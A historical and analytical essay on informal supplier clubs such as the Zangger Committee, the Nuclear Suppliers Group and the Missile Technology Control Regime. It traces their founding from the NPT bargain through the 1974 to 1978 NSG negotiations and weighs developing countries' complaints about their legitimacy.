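# Technology supplier clubs outside treaties and developing countries' trust in later governance

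## Treaties, supplier clubs and what legitimacy means

A supplier club, which diplomats call a multilateral export control regime, is an informal group of states that coordinate their national export controls. Four operate today, covering nuclear, chemical and biological, missile, and conventional military technology, and none is based on a treaty. Members agree on lists of goods and knowledge that firms on their territory may export only with a government licence. Many of the entries are dual-use technology, which has both civilian and weapons uses. For example, a factory can turn some industrial chemicals into either pesticide or nerve gas.

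Most states belong to none of the clubs, and developing countries have complained for decades that the clubs' lists keep them from technology they need. This complaint usually combines three claims: that the clubs treated outsiders unfairly, that developing countries see them as unfair, and that this history lowers those countries' trust in later efforts to govern a technology. Each claim needs different evidence, because a club could be fair and still be resented, and a country could resent a club and still join a later scheme because it benefits from joining.

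### The bargain of 1968

The nuclear clubs grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which governments first signed on 1 July 1968. The treaty divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and, under Article III(1), lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These checks are called safeguards, and they are "full-scope" when they cover all of a state's nuclear material rather than only what a particular supplier sold it.

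The states without weapons got two promises in return. Article IV(1) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (official text from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office) protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Under Article IV(2), they undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The second promise is in Article VI, which commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Mexico proposed amendments to the draft treaty in September 1967. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a collection of negotiating records, Burr (2018) traces the disarmament article to the non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely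 into second class status", so the worry about a two-tier order is older than any of the four clubs.

Article III(2) bars parties from providing a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Article III(3) adds that safeguards must avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

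Governments have never agreed on how Articles III and IV of the NPT relate to each other. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) sets out the main positions. The United States has argued that Article IV gives no unconditional right to a transfer, and that a supplier may first judge whether the transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France has argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that negotiates jointly in United Nations and treaty meetings, holds that the NPT requires full-scope safeguards and nothing more, and that further limits on peaceful transfers are discriminatory.

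The wording gives each side some support. Article IV doesn't mention a supplier's discretion, but the right in Article IV(1) holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", the articles against spreading weapons, and the phrase "fullest possible" leaves open who judges what is possible. No supplier has to supply a particular machine to a particular buyer. The hard case is a state that has joined the treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards but is still refused. The same problem can arise under the biological and chemical weapons treaties, which also contain peaceful-use promises.

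### From a clause to a trigger list

The treaty never defined "especially designed or prepared", which left a practical gap in Article III(2). Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen actual or potential suppliers met informally in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition and on common conditions of sale. Some of the fifteen had not yet joined the treaty. The Zangger Committee (2026), in a working paper for that year's NPT review conference, gives "fair commercial competition" as part of the purpose. A supplier that was alone in insisting on inspections could lose orders to its rivals, so each wanted the others to hold to the same terms.

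The members reached agreement in 1972 and wrote it into two memoranda. Memorandum A defines the nuclear materials, such as uranium, thorium and plutonium. Memorandum B covers plants and equipment, including reactors and plants for fuel reprocessing and uranium enrichment. Together they became known as the trigger list, because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving state.

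Suppose a country outside the treaty wants to buy coolant pumps for a reactor. Under the Committee's conditions the exporting government may allow the sale only if three things hold:

- The buyer will not divert the nuclear material that the reactor uses or produces to an explosive.
- The pumps and that material come under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
- The buyer will not re-export the goods to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards on them.

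The rest of the buyer's nuclear programme could stay closed to inspectors. Suppliers made full-scope safeguards a common condition only in 1992, through a different body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The Committee chose to have no legal force. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, the members exchanged notes in which each declared that it would apply the understandings through its own export law. Most also sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who passed the decision on to all the agency's member states in September 1974. This arrangement made the Committee's list easier to revise than the treaty. Amending the NPT takes a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. The Committee revised its list eight times between 1978 and 2000, and most recently in November 2025, a pace the treaty's procedure probably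 could not have matched. The drawback was that a handful of exporters interpreted a sentence that binds all the treaty's parties.

The list left out technology as such. Article III(2) covers material and equipment, but as Tropepi (2026) pointed out on behalf of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, it does not cover design information for building a reactor, or dual-use goods that could help make a weapon. The Committee also lacked France, a major supplier that had not signed the NPT. An encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, gives the chance to bring France in as one reason for setting up a second body. Newly released archival papers lend that some support. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from them that the second body stayed incomplete until the 1990s, and traces the delay to France.

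NPT parties have given the Committee a qualified welcome. Their 1975 review conference noted its work without naming it. In 1990 one of the conference's main committees named it and urged all states to adopt its requirements, but the conference adopted no final declaration. In 2000 delegates could not agree on a text that mentioned the Committee, and asked only that any supplier arrangement be transparent. The 2010 conference encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines". Suppliers take this to mean their own guidelines, but it could also mean the universal agreements that the Non-Aligned Movement would prefer to the clubs, which the Movement also describes as "multilaterally negotiated".

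### Four clubs and one way of working

The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members, but most of the work on nuclear lists has moved to the first of today's four clubs:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), founded in 1975 after India's nuclear test of the year before, covers nuclear material, equipment and technology and related dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) puts its membership at 48 governments.
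- The Australia Group, founded in 1985, covers goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons. It has 42 member states plus the European Union, by the count in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in April 1987, covers missiles, drones and the technology behind them. The MTCR lists 35 members.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and has 42 members.

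The clubs call their members "participating governments" or "partners". The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union belong to all four. Russia and India belong to three each, and China only to the NSG. The format predates all four clubs. In 1949 the United States, Britain and France conceived the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to run a joint embargo against the Soviet Union. It too was informal and worked through control lists, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it. Readers in Delhi or Brasília could easily see the resemblance, although COCOM targeted a declared adversary and the later clubs target the spread or build-up of weapons.

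All four decide by consensus. In the NSG, a group of technical experts recommends changes to the lists, a consultative group discusses them, and the yearly plenary decides. Any one member can block a new rule or a new member. The MTCR's *Membership* page describes what partners tend to look for in an applicant, such as a working export control system, but admission still requires every partner's agreement. Consensus has become an obstacle at the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia sits with governments that regard its invasion of Ukraine as a breach of the club's principles.

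The guidelines are not legally binding, even after the plenary has agreed on them. Each government writes them into its own regulations and applies them itself. A German firm that wants to export a listed machine, for example, applies to the German authorities, and the club takes no joint decision on any single export. When an NSG member refuses an export, it notifies the others under a system of denial notices that dates from 1992. The refusal is a sovereign act of one government, although 48 governments drew up the list behind it, and the buyer has no common body to appeal to.

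The effects of these controls are also hard to measure, because the NSG does not collect or publish figures on licences, as Maletta and colleagues note. The NSG maintains that its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties. European Union governments issued 813 refusals for dual-use goods of all kinds in 2022, equivalent to 0.04 per cent of the value of the Union's goods exports. Studies of why civilian nuclear power programmes succeed or fail mostly point to domestic politics and economics, seldom to export controls. This is decent evidence against a general blockade, but weaker evidence about any particular country. Nobody counts the sales for which firms never sought a licence, and a small share of total trade can include the one component that a programme lacks.

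The rules clearly reach well beyond the members. Six states, including India and Pakistan, have told the IAEA that they follow the NSG's guidelines. These states, called adherents, apply the rules but take no part in the decisions. In 2015 the NSG's chair reported that 79 United Nations members had adopted nuclear control lists, partly because Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to control exports of weapons-related materials. Most governments lack the staff to write such a list from scratch, so they adopt the clubs' lists. Maletta and colleagues count this as a public good, and it surely is one for a small licensing office, but it also means that states follow rules they did not help write.

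### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether a club may shape the conduct of non-members in this way is a question about legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and setting penalties for breaking them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Perceived legitimacy belongs to the sociological sense and means the belief of those affected that a body has the right to make its rules. The legitimacy gap is the difference between how much a club's rules influence outsiders and how far outsiders accept those rules.

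Buchanan and Keohane use the example of a club. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to comply with each rule, whatever she thinks of it. Members of a supplier club have this reason to comply, but an importing country that never agreed to the rules needs a different one.

The Non-Aligned Movement's call for universal negotiation comes close to saying that a supplier club is illegitimate if the states outside it have not consented. Buchanan and Keohane disagree, because requiring the consent of all states would give tyrannies a veto. They also argue that the consent of weak states often means little, since staying out would harm them too much, and that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. This last point does not apply well to supplier clubs, because weak states get some safety in multilateral institutions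 from being the majority, and they are mostly not members of supplier clubs.

Buchanan and Keohane propose several tests of legitimacy in place of consent. An institution must not persist in serious injustice. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and its conduct must match its stated procedures and goals. They also want it to justify its more controversial policies in public and to give outsiders the information they need to criticise it. An institution can fall short on one test and remain legitimate, so legitimacy is a matter of degree.

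In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) draws a simpler distinction, between legitimacy by participation, where people obey rules because they had a part in making them, and legitimacy by results, where they obey because the rules solve problems they could not solve alone. He was writing about citizens and democratic governments, but the distinction is a useful analogy for states because his main worry was a mismatch between those who decide and those who live with the decision. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for them. A supplier club creates this mismatch by design, so its defenders must rely on results, for instance by arguing that a country is safer if its neighbour cannot buy an unsafeguarded reprocessing plant.

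Results alone may not persuade people, though. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) found that procedure and performance both shape popular belief in the legitimacy of such bodies. A narrower range of qualities mattered for security than for economic governance. Their evidence concerns the public, and governments may reason differently. A foreign ministry can denounce a club because it believes the club has no right to make rules, or because denouncing it is an easy way to bargain for access. The Elcano Royal Institute, which sides with the suppliers, complains that some club members encourage the critics elsewhere. Speeches and votes are evidence of perceived legitimacy, but they need checking against what the same governments do.

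### Four questions for every case

The theory can be boiled down to four questions that apply to any club.

1. Who wrote the rules? This is Scharpf's participation. It matters whether outsiders had a vote, a hearing or only a copy of the finished text.
2. Whom do the rules bind? On paper the answer is always the members, and often not even them. In effect it may be every country that buys from them.
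3. What do outsiders get in return? Security counts, and so does access to technology, especially where a treaty has promised it. The comparison is with a feasible alternative and not with an ideal one.
4. Do exceptions follow stated criteria? Buchanan and Keohane cite research on the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s went easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. A club that bends its rules for friends has the same problem, even if each exception is sensible taken singly.

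The Zangger Committee does better on some of these questions than on others. Fifteen suppliers wrote its rules, and the conditions fell on importers that had stayed out of the NPT. The conditions were the same for all such importers, so the fourth question presents little difficulty. The third is awkward because a country that joined the treaty had to open all its nuclear material to inspection, while a country that refused to join could buy the same reactor and open only that reactor. The treaty's non-nuclear parties therefore had the best grounds for complaint on this point.

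## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974 to 1978

On 18 May 1974 India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using reactor technology and material supplied from abroad for civil use. Canada had provided CIRUS, the research reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had provided heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India had not joined the NPT, and CIRUS was not under IAEA safeguards, partly because, as Stewart notes, Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed.

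A month later Canadian foreign minister Mitchell Sharp raised the matter with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Kissinger conceded that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. Sharp asked what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, and Kissinger evidently had no answer. The record of their talk is in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of American papers on the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

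The idea of a suppliers' agreement slightly predates India's test. In March 1974 a committee of senior American officials proposed talks with other sellers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Either can produce material for a bomb, so officials call both "sensitive". The American committee worried, among other things, that other suppliers might ignore the Zangger Committee's list if they thought France would undercut them by selling without safeguards. India's test gave the plan the high-level attention it had lacked.

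In a State Department discussion paper of July 1974, Jerome Kahan and Charles Van Doren set out the American motives. They put the danger of nuclear war first, but also warned that nuclear capabilities would give other nations a "sense of greater independence" and so reduce American influence. Critics of the supplier clubs have long suspected this second motive, which these American officials stated in writing as an addition to the first.

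### A small meeting of sellers

Kissinger decided to go ahead at a staff meeting on 2 August 1974. He did not want the United States to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America, so other governments should share the work.

Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a larger, well-publicised conference with many more countries. Kissinger chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach consensus. Western suppliers had met secretly before, in the 1960s, and those meetings caused some consternation in states such as South Africa when they became public.

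The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The Soviet Union exported little at the time, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and could become a major seller. The Americans assumed that Moscow should take part from the start. They were less sure how it would feel about being the only Communist state among American allies, so they planned to describe the first group as the "nucleus" of a larger one that could include Soviet allies. The State Department approached Moscow on 17 October 1974.

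The suppliers formed a group outside the NPT for two reasons, even though the treaty's Zangger Committee already had a trigger list. The treaty did not cover technology, so a firm could sell the know-how for an enrichment plant without triggering safeguards. France had also stayed out of both the treaty and the Committee. Van Doren told British officials that the Committee's link to the treaty had made it unacceptable to France, and that a broader wording might have been wiser.

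France's decision also affected who else would attend. By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France, and American officials thought Japan unlikely to join without France. France, which had rejected the treaty, could therefore decide whether the treaty's supporters got their meeting.

Standing outside the NPT weakened the group's legitimacy. No importing country had consented to whatever its seven members might agree among themselves, whereas the treaty's parties had at least accepted Article III, however they read it.

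### The terms France set

Bringing France in took months of secret talks. French officials said they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and that others would accuse them of ganging up on countries outside the NPT and even on some inside it. They were just as worried about being isolated at the meeting and seen as a "renegade" on proliferation. An American proposal for stricter conditions on exports to unstable regions struck them as "dangerous ground". These views come from American and British records, because France has closed its nuclear files to researchers indefinitely.

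France still had reasons to join. Kissinger's advisers calculated that France would not want new nuclear powers to erode its status, or new enrichment plants to undermine its investment in its own. It also relied on the United States for highly enriched uranium. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had become more concerned about proliferation, though the Americans did not know this yet. French officials told the British that they were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier could use lax conditions to win orders. But they did not want a nuclear version of COCOM, the Western embargo committee.

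In April 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances on three points, which Kissinger gave to the French ambassador on 18 April and then put in a letter:

- Decisions would need consensus, so that the others could not outvote France.
- They would have no retroactive effect, so that contracts France had already signed were safe.
- Meetings would be informal and confidential.

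French officials had predicted that such a group would produce only the "least common denominator". George Vest, the State Department official who handled the talks, answered that this was "the nature of such activities". So the secrecy and lack of formal standing, which later critics disliked most, were partly concessions to the member most anxious about looking like part of a cartel.

Some accounts date the NSG from 1974, when the invitations went out, and others from 1975, when the seven first met in London. The National Security Archive dates that meeting to 25 April, but *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference*, a memorandum from Elliott and Lodal to Kissinger, dates it to 23 April.

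### How one refusal set the rules

According to Elliott and Lodal, the seven generally agreed at their first meeting that a buyer should promise not to use the goods to make a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them physically and impose the same conditions on any resale.

The suppliers disagreed about sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States wanted to limit these sales to buyers that accepted full-scope safeguards. France refused, and West Germany generally supported France. The other suppliers, whatever they thought of the proposal, would not accept stricter conditions than France did. The same problem of competition between suppliers had led to the creation of the Zangger Committee.

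The Americans based the next draft on what they thought France could accept. Under it, the supplier and buyer would agree on where to reprocess and store nuclear material. The buyer would need written consent to enrich uranium to weapons grade. The plants would be multinational, the supplier would help run them, and any copy of a plant would fall under the same restraints as the original. The United States was seeking similar terms in its agreement with Iran.

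Before the third meeting, in September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour of full-scope safeguards and two more that would go along if France did, leaving only France firmly opposed. When the Canadians pressed for the safeguards, the French replied that requiring them was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had chosen not to accept them.

India or Brazil could have made the same argument, and it has some force. States are free to refuse the NPT, and a suppliers' rule that requires buyers of reactors to accept the treaty's main obligation takes away much of that freedom. France was also protecting its own position, since it too had refused the treaty and had nuclear plants to sell.

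As an alternative, the French offered what negotiators called the contamination principle. Inspectors would follow any material produced in an exported plant, so if a country bought a reactor, they would track its plutonium through later stages. France called this the "practical equivalent" of the Canadian proposal. It would have been nearly equivalent for a country that imported everything, but a country could still have kept inspectors out of a reactor it had built itself and supplied with its own fuel.

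Kissinger chose not to press France, although his own opening paper had in substance included full-scope safeguards. In October, the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to him about the "crass business interests" that regarded proliferation as insoluble and wanted to go ahead with sales. Britain proposed a compromise that satisfied nobody, and France agreed only to reconsider the question later.

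### What the guidelines required

The seven finished their guidelines in November 1975. Springsteen (1975), in *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines*, sent the result to the White House at the end of the year. The main provisions were:

- The buyer's government gives an assurance that it will not use the supplies to make a nuclear explosive.
- The buyer protects the installations and material against theft and sabotage.
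- Suppliers transfer items on the trigger list only under IAEA safeguards.
- Suppliers show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and encourage multinational plants or a role for the supplier in running them.
- An exported enrichment plant does not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's authorisation.
- The buyer gives assurances about passing the goods on to others.
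- Suppliers consult one another regularly about sensitive cases, so that a sale does not add to the risk of conflict or instability.

The two-page trigger list built on the Zangger Committee's but went further on technology by including the know-how for operating a gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. It left out dual-use goods.

The guidelines were a modest result for a group that had set out to prevent another nuclear test like India's. In 1976, suppliers following them had to be cautious about selling enrichment plants, but they could still sell one to a country outside the NPT. The buyer had to accept inspection of that plant and the limit on enrichment, though it could keep inspectors out of a separate plant it had developed on its own. Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but could not prevent "indigenous"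 development.

Legally, the guidelines were only "common policies" that each government carried out in its own way. France wanted them to look non-discriminatory and asked for confirmation that they would apply equally to buyers inside and outside the NPT. They still discriminated, because they covered only exports to states without nuclear weapons. British officials listed among their aims in the summer of 1975 that the guidelines should not affect Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state. Stewart thinks the other nuclear-weapon states probably had similar conditions.

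### Choosing new members

At the November 1975 meeting the group also agreed to expand. It looked for countries that had asked to join, that supplied nuclear goods or might do so, or that were likely to share its objectives. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden joined during 1976. Switzerland waited until it had ratified the NPT and became the fifteenth member in April 1977, at the group's seventh meeting. *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file, describes that meeting.

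The members discussed several other countries but did not admit them. They decided that inviting Australia as a uranium supplier would oblige them to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. Niger and Gabon were developing countries that supplied the raw material for the whole industry. The members also discussed "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. The United States hesitated over Brazil, partly because it was holding separate talks with Brazil and did not want to expose them to the Soviet Union.

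The members recognised that buyers might belong in the group. There was a different diplomatic reason for delay in each case, and the combined delays left the group made up of fifteen industrialised states.

### Rivalry among the sellers

The Soviet Union was a founder of the NSG, and three of its allies joined in 1976, so the group was not simply a set of rich Western states shutting out the poor. The Soviets were often stricter than the Western Europeans. In April 1977 they joined Britain in proposing an amendment that would require safeguards on a buyer's full fuel cycle, which most delegations supported but France did not. The State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977), a telegram to American embassies, reported that by that September the Soviets were threatening to leave the group as hopeless because France and West Germany were blocking progress.

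The early disputes were also largely about what Western firms were selling. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar 2018) describes how France and West Germany pursued commercial and strategic interests through nuclear assistance to Pakistan, Brazil, India and others. In 1975, West Germany agreed to help Brazil build an extensive nuclear industry, including reprocessing. American officials thought the safeguards were too loose and cited the deal in arguing for a quick start to the suppliers' group. France, meanwhile, had a contract to provide Pakistan with a reprocessing plant.

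The Soviet news agency TASS also expressed concern about the West German deal with Brazil and a French deal with South Africa in a report on a 1976 meeting of the group, known as the "London Club". This account comes from *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), which summarises a letter from the British embassy in Moscow.

The group had little direct power over these contracts, which remained a matter for bilateral talks. The United States pressed its allies separately. In 1976 most members were receptive to an American proposal for lasting restraint on sensitive exports, but West Germany was uneasy about it because of its deal with Brazil.

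For much of the period, the main conflict was between suppliers that wanted strict conditions and suppliers that wanted to keep selling, rather than between suppliers and the countries they excluded. But developing countries were the customers in question, and they had no representative at the talks.

The group's failure to agree to require full-scope safeguards also left developing countries inside the NPT at a disadvantage to buyers that had stayed outside. Canada told the IAEA's General Conference in 1977 that it had made full-scope safeguards a condition of its own exports partly to remove this disadvantage. France blocked the same rule in the group, which spared India and Pakistan a demand they resented but left NPT members such as Malaysia with worse terms than theirs.

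### Publishing the guidelines

The guidelines stayed mostly secret for more than two years. The *Financial Times* reported on the talks in October 1975, to the dismay of British officials, who feared the article would damage cooperation with France. Exporting firms also had to know the rules to follow them. At the November 1976 meeting, the members still chose to wait, according to the State Department's *London Nuclear Suppliers’ Meeting, November 11* (1976).

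Jimmy Carter became US president in January 1977 and reversed Kissinger's approach. American diplomats now lobbied openly for full-scope safeguards. When fifteen states met that spring, the agenda included these safeguards, sanctions and enlargement of the group, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting, April 28-29, 1977* (1977). France and West Germany held out against full-scope safeguards. By September the Americans' main goal was to keep the group from dissolving.

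At their meeting of 20 and 21 September 1977, the members agreed to publish their guidelines. In a telegram two days later, the State Department said it would have preferred to wait until the guidelines included full-scope safeguards. It nevertheless saw "some merit" in defusing the criticism that the group was a secret cartel, because outsiders probably imagined the decisions to be harsher than they were. The department also noted that members of Congress had criticised the secrecy and that the Dutch and the Swedes were uneasy about it, so the cartel charge was one of several pressures to publish.

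West Germany raised a related objection at the same meeting, with some support from Japan and Canada. It wanted to change the article that limited the guidelines to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, because it feared how the public and parliaments would react to a text that seemed to widen the NPT's division between those states and the nuclear-weapon states. The attempt failed. The group's members had thus identified two of the main complaints against it, secrecy and unequal treatment, before they published anything, but they dealt only with secrecy.

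The suppliers managed publication carefully. No government would release the guidelines until all were ready and the British chairman was satisfied with the covering notes, partly so that nobody would think the suppliers' consensus was breaking down. The United States also wanted to delay publication until after an international conference on the nuclear fuel cycle that October. The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, on the basis of letters from the fifteen governments.

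### First reactions

The IAEA's General Conference opened in Vienna five days after the London meeting ended, so its records show what developing countries were saying while the guidelines were still secret. Pakistan's speech was the sharpest. According to the IAEA's record for the morning of 27 September 1977, its delegate accused certain industrialised countries of "a calculated policy of placing embargoes" on nuclear technology in the name of non-proliferation. He said that no group could get the results it wanted by imposing its conditions unilaterally. He called for talks between suppliers and recipients, possibly under the IAEA, and insisted that suppliers honour existing agreements.

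That last demand was clearly about Pakistan's reprocessing plant. Stewart writes that France had told Pakistan in March that it was cancelling the plant, yet the Pakistani delegate still described it as under construction with French cooperation. Stewart also points out that Pakistan had by then begun a weapons programme based on enrichment. These facts show why the suppliers gave little weight to Pakistan's assurances, though they don't invalidate its complaint about unilateral rules.

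Brazil, by contrast, did not attack the suppliers. Its delegate defended the West German deal and called its safeguards agreement perhaps the most complete ever signed under the IAEA. Brazil had a willing seller, so a quarrel with the suppliers as a group would not have helped it.

India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's formation, did not mention it either. According to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1978), which covers the same afternoon, India objected to the spread of safeguards into technical assistance and asked for an end to any discrimination in such help. Argentina objected to "exaggerated application of safeguards" and to donors who reserved their contributions for NPT members. Nigeria spoke about seats on the IAEA's board and said that only a few industrialised countries enjoyed the benefits of nuclear technology.

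Malaysia's speech is harder to discount than Pakistan's because Malaysia had joined the NPT, firmly supported safeguards, and was about to receive an American research reactor through the IAEA. Its delegate still reported that developing countries had come to suspect that the alarm about proliferation was a way to deny them technology, and he cited the promise in Article IV of the NPT. Yugoslavia, another party to the treaty, complained that a small group of countries maintained a monopoly on nuclear technology. It wanted broad international solutions based on equal rights.

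These speeches are good evidence of distrust, but only some of it concerned the NSG. Many speakers had a more immediate worry about the IAEA's budget, in which spending on inspections was growing much faster than spending on technical assistance. Pakistan came close to naming the suppliers' group, while most others described a general pattern of restriction.

Some developing countries were more direct in private. On 3 November 1977 Joseph Nye, the American official in charge of non-proliferation, met delegates to the United Nations, most of them from developing countries. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* lists their questions, which came mainly from Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and Yugoslavia. The delegates asked why the London Club had not admitted recipient countries, and whether the United States would stop developing weapons itself or only ask others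 to accept stricter inspections. Yugoslavia and Pakistan were also promoting a United Nations resolution on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

Nye said the United States was interested in opening the club to other participants. Canada had similarly denied, at the Vienna conference, any intention to create a group of suppliers only. But in the September telegram, the State Department had welcomed the need for unanimous approval of new members because it would stop others from bringing in countries that opposed stronger guidelines. The offer of membership was probably sincere only for countries that already agreed with the group.

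Publishing the guidelines did not satisfy India. In September 1978, seven months after they appeared, its delegate in Vienna spoke of a "growing obsession with hypothetical proliferation", according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1979). He said the amounts of nuclear material in peaceful use that caused such concern were tiny compared with those in weapons programmes. He wanted safeguards on all nuclear activities in all states, including the nuclear powers. This objection was to the content of the rules, so publishing them could not resolve it.

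### Why the meetings stopped

The full group did not meet for more than thirteen years after September 1977. The Carter administration had moved its efforts to the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study of whether countries could have nuclear power with less risk of weapons. Unlike the NSG, it was open to developing countries. Nye later told Stewart that the evaluation had served to put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

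France opposed another meeting and cited the reaction of developing countries as a main reason. French officials told the British in 1978 that a meeting would revive the feeling among non-members that the suppliers were ganging up. The British expected, according to a letter of 27 June 1978 summarised in *Page 3 from FCO 661098* (2023), that developing countries would question the need for a meeting that might seem to be considering changes to the published guidelines. Those countries also remembered an understanding that they could continue their nuclear programmes without interference during the fuel cycle study.

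France also had a more selfish reason. The State Department noted in September 1977 that the French did not want another meeting at which the other suppliers isolated and criticised them. It is hard to say how much of their concern for the developing world was genuine, but the argument was at least plausible enough for them to use.

West Germany's position is less clear. Stewart lists it among the governments that wanted more meetings. *Pages 15-17 from FCO 661098* (2023), another summary from the British files, reports that it opposed holding another before the fuel cycle study ended, and the American telegram of 1977 also describes it as siding with France. The contemporary documents seem more reliable on this point.

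As early as 1976, Britain had learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary uses that can also drive enrichment centrifuges. The guidelines did not cover such dual-use goods, and with meetings paused, the suppliers had no forum for adding them. Britain had to approach other manufacturing countries one by one, and controls spread slowly and unevenly.

When Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components in 1981, it took them to the Zangger Committee. British officials explained that the Committee had more members than the Nuclear Suppliers Group and drew its authority from commitments under the NPT, so it was less open to criticism as a discriminatory body from the G77, the developing countries' negotiating group at the United Nations. This is unusually direct evidence that a club's poor standing among outsiders could affect what its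 members did. However, the Committee could deal only with items specially designed for nuclear use, and the measures it adopted were limited.

The NSG met again in The Hague in March 1991, after the Gulf crisis had exposed the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Before the meeting, the Soviet representative to the IAEA's board had told the British that the group should not simply reconvene in its old form, and should include major customers such as India. The Soviet Union did not insist, and the suppliers met without these customers.

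## Why the missile control regime was not made a treaty

While the Nuclear Suppliers Group was not meeting, the United States began to organise another supplier club, for missiles. In the late 1970s American officials grew worried about rocket programmes in developing countries. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India tested its SLV-3 space launcher in July 1980. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) counts these among the events that most alarmed American officials.

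Most of the missile programmes depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, quotes a 1980 report in which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component" under ordinary commercial licences. This dependence made export controls attractive, because a handful of governments could slow missile programmes by controlling the parts, without asking anyone else to agree.

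### Seven governments in secret

On 30 November 1982 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 70, which ordered American agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles, to control civilian rocket technology as strictly as military technology, and to bring in the other suppliers. Talks began in 1983 with Britain, France, Italy and West Germany, and Canada and Japan joined later. NTI's chronology *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* records an interim agreement in 1985, and the seven governments announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987. Ozga writes that even then France, Italy and West Germany did not publicise their part in it. She adds that the new restrictions were "virtually identical" to existing American ones, so the talks largely extended one country's export policy to six allies.

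The seven left out the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles and had sold Scud-Bs to several Arab states. American officials said that close allies should settle the rules first and invite others later. Bowen thinks it more likely that they expected the Soviets to be hostile, because the Soviet Union earned money and influence from its missile sales. In 1974, by contrast, the Americans had wanted the Soviet Union in the nuclear group from the start. China was also absent from the missile club, and both the Soviet and Chinese governments came to regard it as directed against them.

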